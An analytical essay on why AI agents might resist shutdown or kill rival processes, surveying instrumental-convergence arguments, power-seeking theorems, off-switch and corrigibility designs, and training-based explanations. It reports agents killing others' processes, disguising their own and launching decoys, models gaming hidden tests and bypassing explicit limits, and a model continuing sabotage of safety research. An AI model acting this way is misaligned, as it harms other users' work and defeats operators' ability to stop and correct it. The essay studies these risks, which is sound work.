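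A safeguard for a shared computer is hard to specify in advance. A rule against killing other agents' processes would not stop an agent from sending so many requests that those processes ran short of resources. Omohundro argued similarly in his conference talk that if modifying itself helped an AI with its goals, the AI would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to do what it was prevented from doing. An agent that gave weight to other people's work would have no reason to look for ways around the rule.

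Valuing its rivals' tasks does not always stop an agent from killing them. Suppose the three agents each value all three tasks equally. With two hours, killing both rivals leaves one finished task instead of three, so none of the agents would do it. With one hour, killing both leaves one finished task instead of none, so an agent that only counted finished tasks would approve. To leave its rivals alone, it would have to prefer the peaceful rota, which finishes just as many tasks, or accept that the choice belongs to the computer's owner.

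The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that killing people is rarely the best way to get coffee. Unless the robot is all-powerful, attacking humans is risky because they will retaliate and might also build other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that killing was the best way in the model as defined, and that the model's purpose was to show that dangerous behaviour needs no emotions. Zador's objection is a good argument against the prediction that robots will attack humanity, but it applies less to a shared server. Killing a process takes one short command, and a rival that has lost its only process may be unable to retaliate.

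LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker motives than built-in ones, and pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but do not try to dominate each other. The formula for when killing a process is worthwhile suggests that an instrumental goal can matter as much as the final goal if the agent is certain to fail without it, but hardly at all if the agent would probably succeed anyway. An orangutan with enough fruit nearby has little need to dominate others, just as the agents with two hours have little need to kill competing processes.

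Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure what people want. In the model of *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), such a robot can benefit from leaving its off switch alone, because a sensible human who presses it probably knows that the robot's plan was bad. This might make an agent accept a shutdown order from its user. It would not give the agent the same reason to let a rival kill it, since a rival that wants the quota gives no evidence about whether the agent's plan was good for anyone. Being killed by a competitor seems closer to the lightning strike that the paper contrasts with a human's decision, because the strike also carries no information about the plan.

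*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes that agents normally have a set of goals with different weights, and that something that helps with one goal can harm the set as a whole. An agent therefore won't necessarily pursue survival just because it helps with one goal. Similarly, money would help most people with most of their plans, but few rob banks to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that even if agents do pursue subgoals such as survival and resources, the claim that they will do so to the point of catastrophe is much stronger, and finds that the leading arguments for that claim fail.

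Both objections are sound, but neither rules out the process killings that Anthropic saw. Robbing a bank is difficult and carries a long prison sentence, so the drawbacks far outweigh the gain. Ending an unfamiliar process in what looks like a private directory takes little effort and has almost no drawbacks for the agent, so even a weak commitment to the task could be enough if the agent gave little thought to whose process it was.

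### Striking first

So far the rivals have been passive, but they may be making the same calculation. Suppose two agents share a directory, and each must decide whether to kill the other's process without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Agent refrains** | 4 | 0 |
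| **Agent strikes** | 3 | 1 |

Both agents do best if neither attacks. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival gets 3, perhaps because it spends time on the attack and loses the rival's useful files. If both attack, each saves a little of its work, while an agent that is attacked but doesn't attack loses everything.

Let *r* be the probability that the rival strikes. An agent that strikes can expect a payoff of *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 3, which is 3 − 2*r*. An agent that refrains can expect *r* × 0 + (1 − *r*) × 4, which is 4 − 4*r*. Striking is better when 3 − 2*r* > 4 − 4*r*, or *r* > 1/2. An agent that would prefer peace should therefore strike once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to strike.

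An agent that wrongly expects an attack can provoke one. Suppose an agent puts the risk that its rival will attack at 10%. Its expected payoff is 3.6 from refraining and 2.8 from striking, so it leaves the rival alone. Then one of its processes disappears, perhaps only because the computer ran out of memory, and it raises its estimate to 60%. Its expected payoff is now 1.6 from refraining and 1.8 from striking. If it strikes, the rival has real evidence of an enemy. Each agent also has to consider what the other expects of it, so even a peaceful agent has reason to worry if it knows it looks threatening. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes: both agents refrain because each expects peace, or both strike because each expects an attack.

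An agent has more reason to strike first when it has more rivals. If five other agents share the directory and each has an independent 15% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is about 56%. Saving work regularly weakens the case for striking first, because an agent that holds back and is attacked can still use what it saved. If that saved work lets it get 0.8 instead of 0, striking first is the better choice only when the risk of being attacked is above about 83%.

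In the game, there is enough for everyone if neither agent attacks, but with the one-hour quota there isn't. An agent that leaves its rivals alone is certain to fail, so it gains by attacking them even if it knows they are harmless. Suspicion is needed to explain a fight only when resources are less scarce.

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about this kind of standoff. Omohundro expected agents to seize resources early, partly to keep others from using them, but he was thinking of unclaimed resources such as those in space. Bostrom acknowledged that competition between agents of similar power complicates the reasons for acquiring resources in ways people did not yet understand. Agents that can exchange messages can also promise restraint, which lowers each side's estimate of the danger if the promise is believable.

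### A task done and a task done by this agent

"Fetch the coffee" can mean that the user should have coffee or that this particular robot should bring it. If two robots set out for the same cup, a robot with the first goal has little reason to avoid being switched off, because the other will bring the coffee. A robot with the second goal fails if it is switched off, even if the other robot delivers the coffee. Omohundro's chess robot has the second kind of goal, because it aims to play chess itself.

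Stopping can matter much less to an agent that only wants a problem solved than to one that wants to solve it itself. Suppose two copies of an agent are working on the same problem, and each has an independent 90% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If one copy stops, that chance falls to 90%, so an agent that cares only about the solution loses nine percentage points by stopping, while an agent that wants to be the one to solve it loses 90.

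An agent that cares only about the solution therefore has no reason to kill a duplicate that would produce it, unless the two get in each other's way. If they share a quota that is enough for only one, one should stop, but the agent should not care which. Ending its own process would work just as well, and better if the duplicate were further ahead. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme version in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so the stronger one can take over. Bostrom similarly expected that software able to copy itself might place little value on the survival of any one copy and more on the survival of its goals.

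Omohundro thought that copies would still usually protect themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Two copies of one model with the same instructions should have little doubt about each other's commitment. But an agent that finds an unfamiliar process in its directory may see from its records only that a program is using the quota, and may not know that the process belongs to a copy of itself or that the copy has the same task.

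Some of the mathematics agents wrote scripts to kill "duplicate" processes while disguising their own. If the duplicates were working on the same problems, wanting the problems solved would explain why an agent removed the extra processes, but not why it kept its own running. The agents may have wanted to finish the work themselves, or failed to recognise the other processes as partners. If the problems were different, each agent could have been protecting a task that no other agent would do. Anthropic does not say whether the problems were the same.

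### Narrow and general convergence

Researchers who study shutdown resistance also disagree about how far an agent's reason to survive extends. In narrow convergence, an agent resists being stopped because stopping would prevent it from finishing its current task. In general convergence, an agent seeks to survive across many situations, perhaps because training has given it a lasting aim or taught it that staying active is useful for almost anything. Narrow convergence is enough to explain the quota example, since the same agents would have no reason to kill competing processes if they had two hours or were told that the task no longer mattered.

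Some researchers are much less alarmed by narrow convergence, where the agent's goal comes from its instructions. Whoever writes the instructions can also say what takes priority over the goal, and better models should understand such priorities more reliably. An agent with a lasting aim of its own might follow those priorities only when they suited that aim.

Others think the distinction makes less difference to the danger. Survival and resources are useful for a great many tasks, so an agent could work out their value again for each new task, without any memory of earlier sessions or a fixed purpose. Thousands of agents with unrelated tasks could all protect their processes, and an operator would have to anticipate every harmful shortcut to forbid it. An instruction to allow shutdown, for example, does not cover killing a rival's processes.

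An agent that preserves itself only to finish its task should let its process end once it has handed in its answers, while one with a more general reason to survive might still try to keep it running. Obedience during a task is harder to interpret. An agent that stops work when told that shutdown takes priority may have no general tendency to preserve itself, or it may have one but give the instruction more weight.

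## What the mathematical results prove about avoiding shutdown

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that survival helps with most goals, but neither counted the goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this for simple environments. They proved that avoiding shutdown is best under "most" reward functions if shutdown is a dead end and the agent cares about the long run. The result is correct, but it supports weaker conclusions about real agents than it seems to, partly because "most" has a special meaning here.

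### One agent and four outcomes

A Markov decision process, the model behind Russell's coffee example, has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate, written γ, sets how much the agent values later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on total discounted reward.

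Suppose an agent on a server can let an operator shut it down or keep running and bring about one of three lasting outcomes: a solved problem, a finished report or a tidy disk. Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning the agent can't leave it. Turner and colleagues fix the environment, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions make each action optimal.

In the simplest model, the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each reward is then equally likely to be the largest, so shutdown is best in a quarter of cases. With *k* outcomes besides shutdown, it is best in 1/(*k* + 1) of cases, which is 10% when *k* is 9 and 1% when *k* is 99.

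The theorem doesn't need random draws. A reward function that favours shutdown might assign 9 to shutdown, 5 to the solved problem, 2 to the report and 1 to the disk. Swapping the values for shutdown and the solved problem produces a function that favours solving the problem. The same swap turns every function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and it never turns two different functions into the same one, so functions that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

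Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. For example, if shutdown is one of four outcomes with different rewards, the rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. By "most reward functions", they mean that in every orbit, at least as many arrangements strictly favour staying on as strictly favour shutdown, so an even split would count. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli proved a stronger bound for a toy environment, where avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for the player to die immediately, because a player who stays alive can reach so many other outcomes.

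Most of those reward functions look nothing like Pac-Man's real score. One might reward the player for standing in a particular corner forever. The theorem counts such a function the same as any other, which matters a great deal when people apply the result to designed agents.

The shutdown result also concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 considers only the next state, so the number of outcomes further ahead doesn't affect its choice. A coding agent with an hour to finish a task is somewhere between these two cases.

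The counting treats every outcome alike. Solving the problem and tidying the disk are also each best in only a quarter of cases. Shutdown differs from many other outcomes because the agent can't leave it, so the agent has to avoid shutdown completely to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues compare this with a robot idling in the centre of a room. Under most reward functions, it isn't best for the robot to stay there forever, but it can still pass through the centre on its way to somewhere better.

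The quarter is therefore a poor forecast. Read as one, it would also imply that an agent told to solve a problem will probably do something else, even though developers work hard to make agents do their tasks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't also reward harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

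### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, across a range of reward functions:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

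If each state's reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two lasting states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, and with three states it has 3/4. The agent on the server starts with a choice of four outcomes, so in the long run it can expect a reward of 4/5, or 1/2 if someone forces it to shut down. Averaged over possible goals, shutdown therefore lowers the agent's long-run reward by 0.3 in this environment.

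Optimal agents do not always seek power, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. In a small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the others it is a detour, because an agent with one specific goal gains little from being able to achieve many others.

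### From optimal policies to trained networks

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent can observe all of it and finds the best possible policy. Agents on shared computers don't meet these conditions. The mathematics agents couldn't see what was killing their processes, and some guessed wrong. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

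Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They argue that the result depends on a property they call retargetability, meaning that changing a decision-maker's parameters, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose the agent on the server considers two of the four outcomes at random and picks the one it prefers, so it often misses the best outcome. Shutdown is one of the two half the time, and if the rewards are random, the agent prefers it in half of those cases. The agent therefore chooses shutdown a quarter of the time, as the optimal agent does.

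This makes the result more general, but it also shows that intelligence contributes little to it. An agent that always chose its worst outcome would also shut down in a quarter of cases, as would one that chose by rolling a four-sided die, because the proportion comes from the number of outcomes. Unlike the die-roller, an agent that plans for a goal will give something up to avoid shutdown. An experiment that only counts how often agents end up shut down can't detect this difference.

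A separate problem is that training a network with reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. A developer rewards certain outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the network to produce more of them. Similarly, a person who learned good manners through praise may not be polite in order to be praised.

Turner later said that the first paper makes this mistake badly, by treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. He added disclaimers, including that the paper assumes reward functions describe a trained agent's goals, which is sometimes untrue. He also came to agree with a critic who argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Turner still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about agents that plan with their own utility function, and that the second paper might apply to realistic agents.

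If a language model makes plans and compares how well they serve a goal, the swapping argument probably applies to the goals it might have had. If it is repeating a routine, we learn very little from counting reward functions, because a huge number of them could have produced the same routine.

### Whether random goals favour survival

Gallow finds that random desires produce no general bias towards survival, which seems to contradict the theorem. Gallow proves that Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent with random desires, is equally likely to prefer either one of any two courses of action.

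Both results are true of the agent on the server. Random rewards are as likely to rank shutdown above solving the problem as below it. But staying on can lead to three outcomes, and shutdown is the best choice only if it ranks above all of them. The bias appears when one compares first steps rather than complete plans. Even if every plan is equally likely to be the best, nearly all the best plans could begin with the same step.

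Gallow accepts a version of this. If Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, because she would take the first prize only if she preferred it to every later one. Sia is therefore biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she will probably play.

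Roulette is an unusual case because the dangerous option is also the one that opens up further choices. Similarly, an agent on a server might risk crashing its own process to run an experiment that would give it more options if it succeeded. But an ordinary shutdown only removes later choices, so the bias Gallow describes usually counts against accepting it. The example refutes the claim that random goals always favour survival, but it is weak evidence against the claim that they usually favour avoiding an off switch.

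Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. An agent that wants to keep its desires has a reason to resist retraining, which is also self-preservation in the behavioural sense. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the bias towards keeping desires and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

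Gallow replies to critics that the assumptions about rationality are standard and that any objection should be to the probability distribution over desires. He says that anyone who thinks Sia would probably seek power should specify their distribution. That demand is fair, and it also applies to Turner and colleagues. Nobody has a good account of how likely training is to produce each possible goal.

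*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* illustrates this weakness with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there and staying is best under most reward functions. On the server, replacing shutdown with nine separate sleep modes would make sleep best in nine of twelve cases.

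Defenders of the theorem have two awkward replies. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to fix. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that all the sleep modes are much the same, but then counting states was never a good guide to what agents want. The second reply is surely right. The figure, whether a quarter or one in a million, therefore depends partly on how finely someone divided up the outcomes, and it is not a sound estimate of the probability that a real agent will accept shutdown.

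The paper's other main objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, and that what it would do under rearranged values tells us little about it. The most natural reply is that training could easily have produced different values, so an agent that accepts shutdown does so only by luck. Whether that is right depends on which values training tends to produce, which the theorem does not establish.

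### Tarsney's argument from available options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) compares the sets of lotteries that an agent can choose from, instead of counting states in this way. A lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He assumes almost nothing about its goals except that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals with any breadth is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

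Once an agent shuts down, it can no longer affect how likely each outcome is. If it keeps running, it can usually leave those probabilities as they would have been without it by doing nothing, or change them by acting. Suppose that if an agent shuts down, other agents will solve its problem with probability 60%. If it keeps running, it can stay idle and leave the probability at 60%, help and raise it to 90%, or interfere and lower it to 10%. The agent should therefore stay on whether it wants the problem solved or unsolved, and has nothing to gain from staying on only if it doesn't care which happens.

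This seems to me the best formal version of the old argument, and it explains why survival looks useful even when we know nothing about an agent's goal. Its one important weakness is the assumption that doing nothing produces the same result as being off, which Tarsney admits takes "a modicum of idealization". If an operator has ordered a shutdown, an agent that stays on but idle has disobeyed, and it is probably still holding memory that someone else needs. An agent that cares about obeying can't get what it wants this way. The argument therefore works for agents that care only about results, such as solved problems, but can fail for agents that also care about how those results come about.

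Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility for two kinds of agent, if an outcome the agent likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

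| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Agent that likes three of the four outcomes** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Agent that likes only one outcome** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which choice gives an agent more useful power depends on whether the agent is easy to please and wants protection against the single bad outcome, or hard to please and wants a better chance of the single good one. Most real choices are like this, because taking one option usually means losing another. For example, killing a competing process gives an agent processor time but may destroy files it could have used.

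Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. An agent's choice about shutdown is easier to predict than most of its choices because shutdown takes away nearly everything it could do, but the size of the incentive to avoid shutdown is still unknown.

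Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that anyone who claims survival "promotes" an agent's goals needs to explain what promoting a goal is. If any increase in the probability of achieving a goal is enough, then survival promotes almost every goal, but so do many trivial things that no agent would bother with.

### The off-switch game

Shutdown is a loss to the agent in all these results, but it can be a benefit in the off-switch game, the model behind Russell's remedy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that is unsure what a human wants. The robot can immediately take an action that might be good or bad for the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

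Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always knows which case it is, deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 more by leaving its off switch alone than by acting at once, even without an order to defer.

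Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the rate at which the human errs, by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. At an error rate of 20%, deferring is worth 4, so the robot should still defer. At 50%, it is worth 1, so the robot does better by acting without asking.

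With the same payoffs, let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose *p* is at least 1/2. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so deferring wins when:

*e* < 1 − *p*

The robot should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60% sure of its plan defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, any human error rate above zero is too high. This is why Zhang and colleagues say that an agent that is certain of its plan has an incentive to disable its switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

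The robot therefore becomes less willing to defer as it learns, because a better model of what people want makes it more confident, while the human doesn't become more reliable at the same rate. A robot that really is right 99% of the time may do more good by ignoring a careless supervisor. But *p* and *e* are the robot's own estimates. An agent that overrates its plan, or takes an operator's caution for a mistake, will calculate that it should resist shutdown in just the cases where people most need the switch to work.

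The game also assumes that the robot wants to serve the human. If a coding agent's only aim is to finish its task, the user's wishes don't affect how much it values finishing. It therefore learns nothing relevant to its aim when a user stops it, and it loses just as much from shutdown whether the user was right or wrong.

### Designs that remove the incentive

If an agent can't be relied on to treat a shutdown command as useful information, designers can try to make it indifferent to shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines one such method, called utility indifference. The agent has one utility function for its task and another for shutting down properly. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent switches to the second function and receives enough extra utility to make up for what it loses.

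Suppose carrying on is worth 8 to the agent and a clean shutdown is worth 1, so the compensation is 7. Before anyone presses the button, the agent expects 8 whether or not someone will press it, so it gains nothing by blocking the button or tricking someone into pressing it. Once someone has pressed it, the agent receives the 7 whatever it does, and still prefers a clean shutdown, worth 1, to carrying on, which is now worth 0.

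The main difficulty is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. If a small monitoring process carries the shutdown signal, and killing that process frees enough memory to raise the value of the task from 8 to 8.1, the agent will kill it. It will do this without any wish to survive, just as it might kill any other process that was using memory it needed. It also has no reason to ensure that programs it starts obey the button. Because of the compensation, it plans as though nobody will press the button, so it won't save its work before a shutdown it knows is likely.

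In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proposes giving agents incomplete preferences instead. Such an agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. For example, it would rather solve five problems in an hour than three in an hour, but it has no preference between either of those and solving nine in two hours.

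This lack of preference can't be ordinary indifference. An agent that valued five problems the same as nine, and nine the same as three, would have to value five and three equally, which Thornley's agent doesn't. Slightly improving one option would also make an indifferent agent prefer it, but it wouldn't give Thornley's agent a preference between runs of different lengths. If blocking a shutdown took effort that left the agent with fewer solved problems at every length of run, the agent would have a reason not to block it, and a longer run wouldn't make up for the loss.

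An agent with gaps in its preferences may be open to exploitation, and Omohundro expected capable systems to remove this weakness. Someone could move the agent from solving five problems in one hour to solving nine in two hours, and then to solving three in one hour, which it likes less than the original five. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down.

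Training a network to have such preferences is the harder problem. Thornley and colleagues proposed a training method that gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of run, so that it learns to vary the length while doing its task well in each. They tested it on simple agents in small grid worlds. A language model on a real server has far more ways to influence how long it runs, including some that nobody thought of in training. It might learn to be neutral only about the kinds of shutdown it encountered in training.

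### Agents with no authority over each other

None of these results covers the situation of the mathematics agents, in which several agents could stop each other and none was in charge. The environments that Turner and colleagues study contain only one agent that makes choices, and everything else follows fixed rules, so they leave out a rival that strikes because it expects to be attacked. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

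One agent's gain in power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so meek that they would go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody loses any. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't defer to each other, as when their shared quota is too small for all their tasks.

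The off-switch game gives an agent a reason to defer to its user but not to a rival. In the designs by Soares and Thornley, the person at the shutdown button has the right to press it. An agent built to either design might let a rival kill its process, and a rival without the same restraint could then take over the machine unopposed.

These designs also don't stop an agent from attacking competing processes. Thornley's agent doesn't care how long it runs, but it would rather solve five problems in an hour than three. If killing a competitor's process frees enough of the quota to solve the other two, the agent has a reason to kill it.

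## The view that agents learned the behaviour in training

Unlike the agents in these mathematical results, which compare outcomes and choose the one they prefer, a real agent might kill a process without comparing anything. If training has made a command the agent's usual response to some kind of problem, the agent may issue it whenever a problem looks familiar, as a driver brakes at a red light without first thinking about collisions. On this view, the mathematics agents may have learned from rewards to remove whatever blocked a task, or they may have been imitating people and fictional machines from their training text. In either case, they didn't need to work out that a rival could stop them from finishing.

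### From reward to habit

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the model so that it does more of whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. In the simplest methods, the change after each attempt is proportional to:

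reward − average reward

Suppose an agent has to test a web server, but an old copy of the server is still running and occupies the port that the new one needs. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when it kills the old copy and 40% of the time when it tries anything else. At first it kills the old copy in 20% of its attempts, so its average success rate is 50%. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, attempts that kill the old copy score 0.4 above the average, and the others score 0.1 below it. Training therefore makes killing more common, until the agent does it almost every time.

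In this calculation, the reward is the same no matter whose process the agent killed. The agent is probably the only user of its training environment, so it can kill any process there without harming anyone. Even if one kill in a hundred destroyed somebody else's work and the grader deducted a full point for it, the average reward for killing would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, and training would still reinforce the habit.

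In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that rewards build habits like this without making the agent want rewards. A robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to recognise and pick up rubbish without caring about the button that delivers the reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward. If Turner is right, rewarding an agent for solving problems could teach it to find and remove obstacles without giving it any preference about its own survival.

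Turner limited the claim to a family of training methods that includes the simple rule above. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner has since accepted that language models already understand the idea of reward when this stage of training begins, so rewards could strengthen a habit of thinking about reward.

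Some evidence supports gwern's view. Anthropic studied a version of Mythos 5 during training and found internal signs, in some coding tasks, that the model was considering how a grader would judge its work. The signs became more common as training went on. Suppressing them mainly changed the model's presentation, such as how much it stressed that it was following instructions.

This dispute matters less for process killings during training, because a model that wants a high score and a model that repeats what scored well would both clear an obstacle. They might differ after release. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, another forum post, points out that an agent whose training has ended still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback. With no grader present, a score-seeking agent would have to imagine one to have a score-based reason to kill a process, while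 an agent acting from habit would need only a familiar-looking obstacle.

### Routine maintenance on the wrong process

Killing a process is the usual advice when a program freezes or a crashed job leaves a copy of itself holding memory, and a coding agent that refused to do it would be hard to use. Some programs also check for an older copy of themselves when they start, and shut it down. When the mathematics agents used scripts to kill duplicates, they may have been applying this normal step to the wrong processes, without realising that others were using the same machine.

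Agents also kill jobs in ordinary work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, lists "killing jobs without explicit permission" and deleting files among the destructive actions Anthropic found in its own coding sessions. Most of those sessions probably had no competing agent, so competition can't fully explain why agents kill other people's jobs.

Anthropic's review of Mythos 5's training also fits a learned tendency to complete tasks by almost any means. Other Claude models summarised several hundred thousand records of the model's attempts, and researchers read the summaries and some of the records. The model had taken finished solutions from a project's history, guessed what a hidden test would check and written its answer to pass, and justified bypassing explicit limits by reading their wording narrowly. Anthropic found no clear case of deceptive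 or very surprising behaviour that wasn't at least roughly aimed at solving the task, and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. A review like this would probably detect a hidden plan to survive more easily than the occasional killing of a stray process, because the killing would look like maintenance.

Maintenance doesn't explain why the mathematics agents launched decoys and disguised a process's name. An engineer might well write a script that kills duplicates, but routine maintenance wouldn't call for either of those steps. They look more like what hackers do in stories.

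### Playing a part

Agents could have learned this behaviour from stories. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a model that has only learned to predict text continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way. If the text begins as a conversation with a helpful assistant, the model plays a helpful assistant. The role can change as the conversation goes on, and the model can draw on a great many characters, including the machine that turns on people to save itself, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.

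In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that, if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues treat remarks like this as performance. Nearly every character who says "I" in the training text is a human who can die and doesn't want to, so a model that imitates them will sometimes talk as though it felt the same.

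An agent's record of its own work is also text that the model continues. Once that record includes vanished processes and a plan to launch "decoys", it reads like a thriller, where further hiding is a plausible next step. A single misunderstanding early in a run could therefore lead to increasingly elaborate behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute found a related weakness when it tested Mythos 5. The model never undermined safety research on its own initiative. But when the institute gave it a record in which it appeared to have already started doing so, it actively continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two other Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute suggests that some contexts may trigger a change in the model's persona. The model may instead tend to finish what it seems to have begun, without any change in persona.

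*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation where they ran short of energy and could share it or attack each other. The prompt's wording had a large effect on one older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which attacked in 83.3% of trials under the standard prompt but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that attacks fell from five to one. Role play explains the drop well, because the second prompt suggests a different story. But an agent that cared about surviving might also attack less if it thought nothing real was at stake.

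In that study, five other models from OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same shortage and never attacked under either prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most trials. All six models had the same incentive, so the difference must come from the models themselves, either from habits learned in training or from how much weight each gave to the other agent.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not been through reinforcement learning, and they say that the effect of such training on their account is unclear. They use a guessing game to show how loosely these models keep to a character. When a model is asked to think of an object, it doesn't commit to one, so if the player gives up and generates the final answer twice, the model may name two different objects. If Mythos 5 kept to its character that loosely, its behaviour in the same situation should vary widely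 between runs. Anthropic found its behaviour highly consistent across repeated runs in about 2,900 test sessions, so later training seems to have made the character much more stable.

Training doesn't necessarily produce a character that is indifferent to survival. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and others in which some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

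An agent can do real harm even if it is only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of an agent that tricks a user into sending real money to a real bank account, and they say the user would find little comfort in learning that the agent was only acting.

### Tests of destructive actions

Anthropic has tested how readily its models take destructive steps to finish a task. For Mythos 5, it used records of real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission or against an explicit limit. Examples include deleting files, changing a live database and bypassing the checks that a project runs on new code. Researchers cut off each record just before the destructive action and let several models continue from there for up to eight actions each.

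The models worked in a simulation. When they asked to read a file that the original session had read, they got its real contents. Claude Opus 4.7 invented all other results from a long description of the environment. It also scored the models' actions from 0 to 10 on several scales, without seeing the reasoning or comments that went with them. Earlier experiments had shown that a model is more likely to be destructive when it continues a record of its own bad behaviour, so the researchers used records from several models and averaged the results.

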